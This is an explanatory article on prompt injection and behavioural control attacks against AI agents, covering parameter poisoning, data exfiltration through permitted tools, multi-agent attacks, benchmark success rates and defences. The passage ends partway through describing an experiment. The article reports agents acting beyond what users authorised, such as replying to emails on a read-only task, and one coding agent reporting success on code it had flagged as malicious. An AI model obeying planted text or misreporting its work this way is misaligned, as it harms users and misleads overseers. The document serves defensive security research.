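# Behavioural control attacks on AI agents: tool calls with attacker-chosen values during legitimate work

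## What is a behavioural control attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that reads its input, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. A behavioural control attack uses outside content, such as an email or a web page, to make an agent take actions the attacker chose. The attacker only has to write something that the agent will later read, and does not need the user's password or any direct access to the agent.

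*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of state over several turns, plans sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The ability to change its environment makes a misled agent more dangerous than a misled chatbot, because the agent may already have sent an email or moved money, while a reader may still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer.

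### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers add descriptions of the available tools to its input. The model can then reply with a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and the values it needs, called arguments, such as a recipient, an amount or a message body. Ordinary software around the model runs the call, turns the result into text and adds it to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input again and either makes another call or gives a final answer. A single task can take many calls, up to 18 for the agent test tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

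Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's October invoice. The assistant finds the invoice in the inbox and looks up the supplier's record. It then calls a payment tool with a recipient and an amount, and tells the user that the invoice is paid.

The assistant had to take those two values from an email and a stored record because the user typed neither of them. But anyone can send an email, and someone who gets text into that inbox might try to make the assistant do an extra task, such as forwarding other messages. They might instead try to change the recipient of the payment the user wanted, which is known as parameter poisoning.

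### Instructions and data in one stream

Both attempts depend on the model treating a stranger's text as if it carried the user's authority. This is called prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison coined in 2022. In the direct form, the text comes from whoever is typing to the model, as OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* explains. In the indirect form, somebody plants text in content that the agent reads while working, and the model treats it as an instruction. The subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) uses the phrase "indirect prompt injection".

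Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads people about the fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

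Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the model's input in a role tag, which labels it as the system's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. They also train the model to give these roles different weight. The model is supposed to use tool output as information and never follow instructions in it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how a model represents those labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable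 weights. With the correct tags, the probe gave the passages of reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The tags therefore made almost no difference to the probe's estimates, which depended on the style of the text.

Text that reads like a user's request but is tagged as a tool's output, as in an indirect prompt injection, also registered inside the model mostly as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least of this confusion to 70% where it found the most.

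This slightly refines David C's account. The probe could learn to detect the tags only because they leave a trace in the model, so the model has some information about where text comes from. But the trace is weak, and an outsider's choice of style can override it. The link between confusion and success across those 1,000 attempts is only a correlation. Probing also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers can get only for models with downloadable weights.

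### The confused deputy

Computer security called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing file. Customers could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

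Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. A program in this position is a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone tricks it into using that authority for them. Here, the customer controlled only an argument, the file name, and the compiler supplied the permission to open the file.

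The payment assistant is the same kind of deputy. Its authority to spend comes from the user, and some of its tool-call arguments come from the inbox. The agent's case is harder to spot because the user who asks it to pay the invoice is honest and a third party supplies the bad value, whereas the Tymshare customer personally supplied the bad file name.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To get output written to a file, a customer would have had to hand over a capability for that file, and no customer had one for the billing records. David C accepts that remedies exist for classical confused deputies but calls language models "inherently confusable", because no fix inside the model can rule out the confusion. Designers therefore have to assume that a prompt injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct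 access to the agent's tools.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Which agents are exposed depends on what they can read and where they can write. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it also reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have supplied;
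- and it has some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

A tool that fetches a web address or loads an image is enough to meet the third condition, as is a link that the user might click. The three conditions don't have to come from different tools. An assistant that can both read and send email meets all three, because an inbox holds private correspondence and accepts mail from strangers. Willison is particularly worried about people who assemble their own agents from tools by different makers. Each tool may be reasonable on its own, but no vendor can see the combination.

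The conditions apply to data theft. To redirect the October payment to another account, an attacker doesn't need access to the user's private files, only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a payment tool.

### Where the name comes from

The term "behavioural control" comes from Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a paper that five researchers at Google DeepMind put out in March 2026. An agent trap, in their usage, is content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that comes across it. They sort traps by the part of the agent that each one targets:

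- Content injection traps target perception, with instructions that software parses but a person looking at the page does not see.
- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning. Slanted or authoritative wording skews the agent's conclusions without any overt command.
- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning, for instance through false statements in a document store that the agent consults.
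- Behavioural control traps target action.
- Systemic traps target groups of agents, such as a signal that sends many similar agents after the same scarce resource at once.
- Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to work on the person who oversees it.

Two of the three subtypes of behavioural control are embedded jailbreaks and data exfiltration. Embedded jailbreaks are passages in outside content that get a model past its safety training (an ordinary jailbreak comes from the user). They often enable a further attack. Data exfiltration means moving private data to someone not allowed to have it. Franklin and colleagues call it a confused deputy attack, in which the agent can read the data, can write to an outside channel, and takes in text that the attacker controls.

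Sub-agent spawning applies to agents that can start other agents. In the paper's example, a code repository causes the agent managing a software project to start a reviewer agent with instructions the attacker wrote, and the reviewer then works with the parent agent's privileges. There is less evidence for this attack. The paper cites one set of experiments, in which hostile content redirected the flow of work among several agents with success rates of 58 to 90%, depending on the system, and calls for more study of the mechanism.

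None of the three subtypes covers a payment to the wrong account, although the paper's introduction lists illicit financial transactions among the possible harms. The invoice case fits the class more because it targets the agent's action than because it matches any subtype. The paper also acknowledges that the classes overlap. Hidden text in an invoice would count as content injection because of how it reached the assistant, and as behavioural control because of what it made the assistant do.

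Some press coverage of the paper was more definite than the paper itself. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* introduced agent traps as "a vulnerability", which suggests a single, patchable flaw. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quoted a post on X in which Franklin said that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and counts some behavioural control traps among the better-understood threats.

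### What OWASP and MITRE call it

Security teams are more likely to see this problem under other names. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. The agent list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), was published in December 2025 and ranks Agent Goal Hijack first, Tool Misuse second, and Identity and Privilege Abuse third. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines goal hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions, and tool misuse as an agent misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs. An attack on the October payment could fit either category. It is goal hijack if the planted text gives the assistant a new task, but closer to tool misuse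 if the task stays the same and only the recipient changes.

OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language model applications ranks prompt injection first for the third year running. Excessive agency, meaning that a model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it should, rose from sixth to third. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real-world incidents, but prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to stop these attacks. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare, and the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded harm.

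MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS covers the stages of the attack in separate entries. *Indirect*, listed under prompt injection, covers injection through a separate data channel such as a website or database. *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the use of the agent's tools, including tools that the user could not reach directly. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers sending sensitive information out in a tool's input parameters "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". It also describes how a poisoned tool can change the inputs and destination of a different, legitimate tool while the victim is using that tool normally.

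Chu objects to sorting threats by type of attack at all, arguing that designers can't learn from a label like "prompt injection" which component is weak or where to put a control. Chu also points out that harm to agents can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take. For example, the user might have authorised the agent both to read an inbox and to make a payment.

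### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Much of the evidence on how often these attacks work comes from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing prompt injection against agents that use tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built four settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the chat service Slack. Each has its own user tasks and attacker goals, which AgentDojo calls injection tasks. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, much like the October invoice, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

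The planted text appears where untrusted text normally would, in the body of an email or the contents of a file. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. Code does this instead of another language model because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. AgentDojo counts test cases and reports the rate alongside benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The two figures should be read together because an agent too weak to make a payment for its user will also fail to make one for an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attacks on each case and count a success if any of them works, which can only raise the rate.

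## How can outside text decide which tool an agent calls and with what values?

An agent's model uses its input, including any outside text, both to choose a tool and to write the arguments. Someone who controls a single email in that input can therefore try to change which tool the agent calls, or just one value in the call.

### One turn of the loop

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, and Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, give almost the same formal account of the agent loop. One turn has four steps:

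1. The software assembles the context, the model's full input for this turn, including earlier tool results.
2. The model picks a tool, or stops and gives its final answer.
3. The model fills in the tool's arguments.
4. The software runs the call with the user's rights.

The model draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | H), where the context H consists of the user's task, the agent's past actions and its past observations (the results that tools returned). In the usual indirect attack, the attacker can change only some of the observations, not the user's words, the system's instructions or the model. But the distribution depends on all of H, so changing one observation can change which tool the model picks and the arguments it writes.

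Outside text enters at step 1 and takes effect at steps 2 and 3. At step 4, the payment service receives a well-formed request with the user's credentials, and the request may contain no sign that a stranger chose the recipient.

Text that enters the context also stays there, and the model rereads it before every later call, so one planted message gives an attacker several chances. In Wen and colleagues' AgentDojo runs of four rounds with no defence, the attack succeeded in 60.53% of cases when the agent met the planted text in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and none in the fourth. Some of this decline would occur whatever the model does, because text in the last result leaves little or no opportunity for another call. The tasks in each group probably differ as well, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rereading.

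An attacker may be able to influence the agent through a tool's name and description, without needing it to open an email. Tool makers write these themselves, and the software usually puts them into the context before any tool has run. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, count this as a separate route because a dishonest description can bias the model towards a compromised tool from the start. *ToolFence* (2026) cites an attack called ToolHijacker that optimises tool descriptions for this purpose.

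If an agent keeps a memory between requests, outside text it reads during one request can affect a tool call it makes during a later one. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The Tuesday request is ordinary, and the agent may not read any new outside text that day.

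### Control-flow and data-flow attacks

Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps, and data flow is the route that values take between them. A control-flow attack on an agent adds or redirects a tool call, while a data-flow attack changes a value in a call the user expected.

He and colleagues distinguish control-flow attacks from data-flow attacks by the tools that the attacker's goal requires. In a control-flow attack, the goal requires a tool that the user's task does not, as when a request to summarise some email ends in a money transfer. In a data-flow attack, the tools for the user's task are enough, and the attacker manipulates the tools' arguments. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise something and publish the summary, but posts content that the attacker chose.

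Wen and colleagues classify attacks by outcome. Control-flow manipulation changes the execution path by forcing the use of an unintended tool or altering which tool the model selects. Data-flow manipulation changes a tool call's arguments by corrupting information the agent relies on. They say the categories can overlap because one attack can do both.

These definitions can classify the same attack differently. Suppose the assistant pays the October invoice correctly, but planted text leads it to make a second payment to the attacker. The second payment is an extra step, so it changes the control flow in the ordinary sense. But it uses the same payment tool, and He and colleagues' test concerns extra tools rather than extra calls, so their test puts the case closer to a data-flow attack. Their test is more useful for predicting whether restricting tools would help.

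Debenedetti and colleagues tried such a restriction in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their tool filter made the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and limited the agent to those tools for the rest of the task. The attack success rate fell to 7.5% of test cases. The filter worked well largely because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker's goal involves sending or changing something. For example, an agent summarising an inbox doesn't need the tool for sending email.

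In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. That share depends on the mix of tasks in AgentDojo and could be much higher for an assistant that mainly pays bills. An agent needs a payment tool to pay an invoice, so taking tools away can't protect the recipient's account number. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, because one result determines what it has to do next.

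A stricter design fixes the calls as well as the tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the plan-then-execute pattern, in which the model writes out its series of tool calls before it processes any untrusted data. This would stop the second payment, because the plan contains only one. But a prompt injection can still manipulate the inputs to the planned calls. An agent following the plan "look up the account number, then pay it" would send the money to an attacker if the lookup returned the attacker's number.

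Girrens and Wang point out that such an attack doesn't need a malicious instruction. A forged invoice with a different account number can be enough, because the agent only has to do its normal job with the wrong data. This is a serious problem for defences that scan outside content for suspicious instructions. *ToolFence* notes that a content classifier doesn't by itself verify that the user authorised a later call's recipient or web address.

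### Parameter poisoning and source authority

Legitimate tasks also use argument values from outside text. The assistant was supposed to take the amount from the October invoice, so a value coming from an email doesn't show that anything is wrong. A rule against all such values would block much legitimate work, as Girrens and Wang found when they enforced a strict rule.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, instead ask whether the source had the authority to supply the value. They write a tool call as a pair, a = (g, θ), where g is the tool and θ stands for its arguments. Each argument depends on one or more facts about the world, such as which supplier the user wants to pay. For a user's task T, a source of information r and a fact f, they define source authority as:

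A_T(r, f) = 1 if r may settle f under task T, and 0 if it may not.

Parameter poisoning happens when attacker-controlled information influences an important argument in θ, even though the source of that information has no authority over the fact in question. The tool g can still be the one the user wanted. Wang and colleagues count the attack as successful when a call that runs contains the value the attacker intended. This happened in 93% of their test cases with one undefended model.

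In the invoice example, T is the user's request to pay the supplier's October invoice. The sources are the supplier's email and the stored supplier record, which outsiders can't edit. A sensible assignment of authority would include:

- A_T(email, which invoice to pay) = 1
- A_T(email, account number) = 0
- A_T(record, account number) = 1

The assistant may use the email to identify the invoice, because the user has no other way of pointing to it. It should take the account number from the supplier record rather than the email, because anyone can write an email and the record exists to hold that information. If the assistant copies an attacker's account number from the email into the payment call, g is still correct but one part of θ is poisoned.

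The email would normally have authority over the amount too, since an invoice is how a supplier tells a customer what is due. A supplier who overcharges may be cheating the user, but this is not parameter poisoning under this definition, because the assistant took the amount from the source the user intended.

A source's authority to supply a value also depends on the task. If the user had asked the assistant to copy the account number from the email into a spreadsheet so that somebody could check it, the email would be the right source. A fixed list of trusted and untrusted senders therefore can't determine which values the assistant should accept, because even a genuine supplier's email has authority over some facts and not others.

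A "source" here can be smaller than a document. A bank's transaction record may contain a date that the bank maintains and a free-text note that the payer typed, and Wang and colleagues treat these as separate sources. They also consider the intermediate facts behind a tool call's argument. It isn't enough for the account number to come from the supplier records if a stranger's text determined which supplier's record the assistant opened. A source can't raise its own authority, so a note that describes itself as official has the same authority as any other note.

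A drawback of this definition is that a source can give the correct value without having the authority to set it. If a supplier changes banks and sends an honest email about it, the new account number is right, but A_T(email, account number) is still 0. A system that enforced the rule would refuse the correct payment until somebody updated the record. Many finance departments would accept that delay for a change of bank details, but it would be harder to accept for every meeting time or delivery address.

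### When the user delegates to the text itself

The value of A_T depends on what the user's request authorises, and requests are often vague about this. The hardest case is when a user says "follow the instructions in this email".

Taken literally, the request authorises the agent to rely on the email for every fact it covers. A payment to an account number in the email would then not count as parameter poisoning, even if a criminal wrote the email and the user lost the money. He and colleagues' defence does not try to prevent such cases. They call them "pure explicit delegation", where the user lets content that an attacker can modify fully determine the action or critical argument the attacker wants. Their example is a request to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. Excluding these cases and attacks that affect only the agent's written answer removed 4 of AgentDojo's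 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests. That is a small share of AgentDojo, but people who use agents to work through shared to-do lists or support tickets may delegate in this way routinely.

Wang and colleagues include partial delegation in their scope, where the user lets outside text settle only part of a decision. In their example, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. Whoever writes the page can legitimately determine which of the two gets the email. But if the agent emails Carol, the text has influenced a choice the user never delegated. In the paper's terms, the page has authority over what language it is in, but not over the list of possible recipients.

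"Follow the instructions in this email" could mean either kind of delegation. If the email is a landlord's guide to setting up a rent payment, the user has presumably agreed to use the landlord's account number, but not to forward last year's tax return. A literal reading of the request would permit the forwarding, while a very cautious one would block the rent payment. Somebody has to work out the sensible answer before the notation can express it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that highly ambiguous requests make the boundaries of authority uncertain.

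*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. A company might configure its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, whose decisions arrive as a tool's output. The assistant should follow those decisions because the company delegated that authority in advance. A document that is merely presented as containing an authoritative decision has no such authority, even if it arrives through the same channel.

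In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether models respect the limits of what a user has delegated. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed prior authorisation for the assistant to act or made an ordinary request, such as asking to confirm a meeting. They gave an email assistant either permission to reply or a task that only involved reading.

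With the read-only task, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't. The false claim added only about four percentage points. The bigger failure was that the model replied about half the time without the user's permission. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. These results cover one family of models, and the system's instructions allowed the assistant to act on requests that fitted a verifiable company policy, which may have encouraged some of the replies.

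When one message contained several requests, agents also treated authorisation for one as authorisation for another in up to 65% of cases. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' definition, under which a source's authority over one fact gives it no authority over another.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will ignore genuine approvals, but accepting them lets an attacker fake one.

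Their argument depends on the assumption that the agent can't check the statement before it has to act. For the October invoice it usually can, because the supplier record exists independently of the email, and it could also ask the user. When an approval exists only as a sentence in a forwarded message, the agent has nothing to check it against, and the dilemma seems real to the extent that asking someone is impractical.

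### Attacks through sub-agents

Some systems split a task among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and assigns parts of it to sub-agents. One sub-agent might read web pages while another runs code. The orchestrator decides what to do next partly based on their reports, so text that one sub-agent reads can influence what another does, even if the second never sees the original page.

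*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents pass to each other, such as the contents of a file, from the metadata that the orchestrator uses to direct the work, such as status reports and error messages. In the paper's attacks, hostile content influenced the metadata. The sub-agent that read the content became a confused deputy, passing the attacker's request to the orchestrator in what looked like a report from a trusted agent. The orchestrator then assigned work to an agent that could run code. This is a control-flow attack in which one agent reads the hostile text and another takes the extra step.

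The tests covered five orchestrators from three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Franklin and colleagues took their range of 58–90% from these experiments. It matches the results for GPT-4o across the five orchestrators in a test that began with a malicious web page. Averaged over all the models, the results of that test were 45–64%, and individual pairings of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 90% of attempts when the attack began on a web page, but in 8% when it began in a local file. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, although the structural weakness doesn't depend on a particular model.

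Earlier forms of indirect prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of attempts against the same frameworks. GPT-4o also never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly. The caution of individual agents did not protect the whole system. In several of the Crew AI runs, a coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the agent to run the code.

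The AutoGen experiments are weaker evidence for the sub-agent spawning traps that Franklin and colleagues describe, in which the parent agent creates a new agent. In the experiments, the sub-agents already existed, and the attack redirected work among them. Creating an agent would be a further step, but it can also be a tool call that takes the new agent's instructions as an argument. The same question then arises as for an account number, namely who has authority to set the value.

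Splitting the work between agents can also reduce exposure. In a design by Wen and colleagues, isolated sub-agents read the outside text and return only values in a predefined format to the main agent. This keeps a stranger's instructions out of the main agent's context. A check on format alone would still let through an attacker's account number if it had the right number of digits.

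## How does private data leave through a call the agent is allowed to make?

Private data can leave through tools the agent has permission to use in two ways. Planted text can lead the agent to look up something private with one tool call and send it away with another, adding calls that the user's task did not need. Or the agent can copy private data already in its context into an argument of a call it was going to make anyway.

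An assistant paying the October invoice can leak the user's bank balance by putting it in the payment's message field. If it pays the right supplier the right amount, the list of calls looks exactly as it should. If the assistant also opened last year's tax return and emailed it to a stranger, anyone reading the list would see two calls that have nothing to do with the payment.

### Fetching private data and then sending it

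Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested this on a simple agent with one tool for searching a company's internal knowledge base and another for retrieving web pages. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post where a human reader would not see them, and a user asked the agent to summarise the post. When the attack worked, the agent looked up a secret belonging to a fictional Project Alpha, put it into a web address on the researchers' server and requested that address, which left the secret in the server's log.

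The agent had no tool for sending email or uploading files, but a tool for reading web pages was enough to leak data. Requesting a page sends its address to the server, and the address can contain data. Willison therefore counts such a tool as a way for data to get out, although a company might well have thought of it as read-only.

The attack succeeded in 72.4% of attempts with xAI's Grok 4, 28.3% with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, 6.0% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and none with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Larger models were not consistently more or less likely to leak data. Qwen3 235B leaked more often than the 32B version (8.2%), but in Nous Research's Hermes 4 family the larger model leaked in 0.1% of attempts and the smaller one in 6.0%. A low rate may mean that a model failed to carry out the steps of the attack, not that it resisted them.

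Rall and colleagues tried each version of the planted text only once, so an attacker with several attempts would probably do better. But they sent the agent straight to their own page, whereas an attacker would first have to get the agent to find the page. They also added no defences beyond the models' own training.

An agent that operates a web browser can often reach much more than a knowledge base. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) set up a travel website with visitor comments, posted hostile ones, and asked browser agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. The hostile comments presented the attacker's step as a helpful part of the agent's task, rather than telling the agent to abandon it.

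What the agents could give away depended on where their browsers ran:

- Do Browser is an extension inside the user's own browser, so it has the user's logged-in sessions and saved passwords. It sent the researchers' server the login details of a test Facebook account, which the browser had filled in automatically.
- Browser Use starts a fresh browser with no saved passwords, but runs on the user's computer. It opened a local system file and submitted the contents to the researchers' server.
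- OpenOperator runs remotely, with no access to the user's files or sessions. The documented attack on it crashed the browser and took no data.
- OpenAI's Operator also runs remotely, but can keep logins that the user enters. The documented attacks made it post an unwanted comment, visit another site and give a false summary.

The June 2025 version of this research covers four agents and gives percentages for only one, Browser Use, although Franklin and colleagues summarise the research as showing success rates above 80% across five agents. The researchers ran 20 trials on Browser Use for each combination of attack and model, and attacks that stole a local file or made unwanted social media posts succeeded in 80–100% of trials. The more complex attacks sometimes needed small changes of wording for a particular model, so the rates apply to an attacker who can adjust the text and give little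 idea of how often a first attempt would work.

The other study whose success rate Franklin and colleagues cite, about 20% on average, used a different kind of attack. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo's simulated bank to test attacks on personal details that the agent had already seen while doing the user's task, such as an account balance or a home address. The agent only had to make one extra call, which emailed the details to the attacker. This attack falls between the two patterns because the data was already in the context, but sending it took a call that the user had not asked for.

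The researchers tested six models on 16 banking tasks combined with four versions of the attack, each requesting different data. They counted an attack as successful if any of the sensitive data got out. The average attack success rate was around 20% for most models, while Meta's Llama 4 17B reached 40%.

The averages combine four versions with very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the attacker did not ask for a password, and in none when the attacker asked for the password alone. When the attacker asked for the password and one other detail, several models sent the other detail but withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 gave away the password in that test, in 18.75% and 12.5% of cases respectively. When the attacker asked for the password and two other details, more models leaked the password at least occasionally. Alizadeh and colleagues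 think safety training probably explains the caution about passwords. If so, that training protects data that sounds secret much more than it protects data such as a home address.

They then added 32 banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded around 15% of the time on average, and more often when the user's task was to look up account information or manage login details than when it was to transfer money. This fits earlier findings that an injection works better when it resembles the user's request.

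The 80% rate for browser agents and the 20% rate for banking agents are not directly comparable, because the two studies tested agents differently. Shapira and colleagues repeated a few attacks many times on simple tasks and sometimes adjusted the wording to the model. Alizadeh and colleagues used one generic wording across many different tasks, and their average includes requests for passwords that most models refused. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing only the data requested moved the rate from 0% to 93%, a bigger gap than the one between the two studies. Newer models have also replaced those that both teams tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so neither figure is an estimate for agents in use now.

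### Access to data and authority to pass it on

When an agent copies data into a call it was going to make anyway, there is no extra call to notice or block. Whether the copying counts as a leak depends on where the data goes and why. The payment assistant may need to see the user's bank balance to check that it covers the invoice, but that doesn't entitle the supplier to see it.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, describe this as a gap between access and authorisation. An agent can access everything in its context, but authorisation covers only a particular use of that data, such as sending it to a particular recipient. Ordinary tool permissions control whether an agent may call a tool, but not which data from its context it may put in each argument.

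The distinction draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. On this theory, privacy is a matter of whether information flows appropriately for the setting, so the same fact can be fine to share in one place and wrong to share in another. Five things describe a flow:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the person the information is about
- the type of information
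- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the sender may share it

A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom expects the doctor to share it with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The information and the sender are the same in both cases, and only the recipient differs. Dong and colleagues give the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support.

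Computer security had rules about purpose before language models. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points to database systems that attach permitted and prohibited purposes to data, so that a person's right to read a record depends on what they want it for. Such rules are harder to apply to an agent because it puts everything it has read into one context, where text doesn't reliably keep its original restrictions.

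Dong and colleagues turn these ideas into a condition that software can test:

Violation(d, s, p, r, f) = present(d, context) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

Here d is a datum, s is the source it came from, p is the purpose of the operation, r is the destination and f is the argument field that the model filled in. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A violation occurs when the datum was in the model's context, the model put it (or something derived from it) into the field, and the policy does not allow that datum from that source to go to that destination, in that field, for that purpose.

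In the invoice example, d is the user's balance, s is the bank's record, p is paying the October invoice, r is the supplier and f is the payment's message field. The policy would not allow this combination. If the user had asked the assistant to report the balance to an accountant, the policy would have allowed it, because p, r and f would be different even though d and s would be the same.

Wang and colleagues define parameter poisoning by source authority, meaning whether a source may set a value. The test here is whether a value may go to a particular destination. A call can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the balance in the payment message is accurate and comes from an authoritative source, so it isn't poisoned, but the supplier still shouldn't receive it.

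A violation in this sense happens as soon as the model writes the argument. Dong and colleagues use the term "executed disclosure" only for cases where the software also runs the call. The distinction is useful because a check on the arguments could still stop the data before the call runs.

Deciding what "allow" should return is the difficult part. Researchers can write the policy themselves for an experiment, but in ordinary use hardly anyone writes down a permission for every combination of datum, purpose, destination and field. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice states almost none of them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* proposes deriving temporary permissions from the user's current request, but acknowledges that permission to take an action doesn't prove that every later use of the data it returns will comply with a privacy purpose.

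### The Claws in Plain Sight experiment

Dong and colleagues tested whether models would copy prohibited data into a tool call that the task required. Each session gave a model an invented customer profile listing age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The profile appeared in the conversation, a stored memory, a document or an earlier tool result. The model had to draft neutral background for a product offer and return it as the arguments of a tool call. The call's format included fields that could hold all four personal details, but the policy prohibited using those details for this purpose.

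The attack came in a memo that appeared to belong to the task. It claimed that the personal details were required, for example for compliance. The researchers varied the pressure over six levels, from no memo at all to a memo in which a supposed compliance lead overrode other instructions. They crossed these with four levels of privacy policy:

- The model saw no privacy rule, although the researchers' own policy still prohibited the four details.
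- The model saw a general rule to use as little personal data as possible.
- The rule named the four details and prohibited sending them without authorisation.
- The rule also tied authorisation to the purpose and destination, and stated that it took precedence over memos and claims of authority.

Each of five models was tested once on all 24 combinations of six pressure levels and four policies, for a total of 120 sessions. A session counted as a leak if the arguments contained an exact copy of at least one of the four details.

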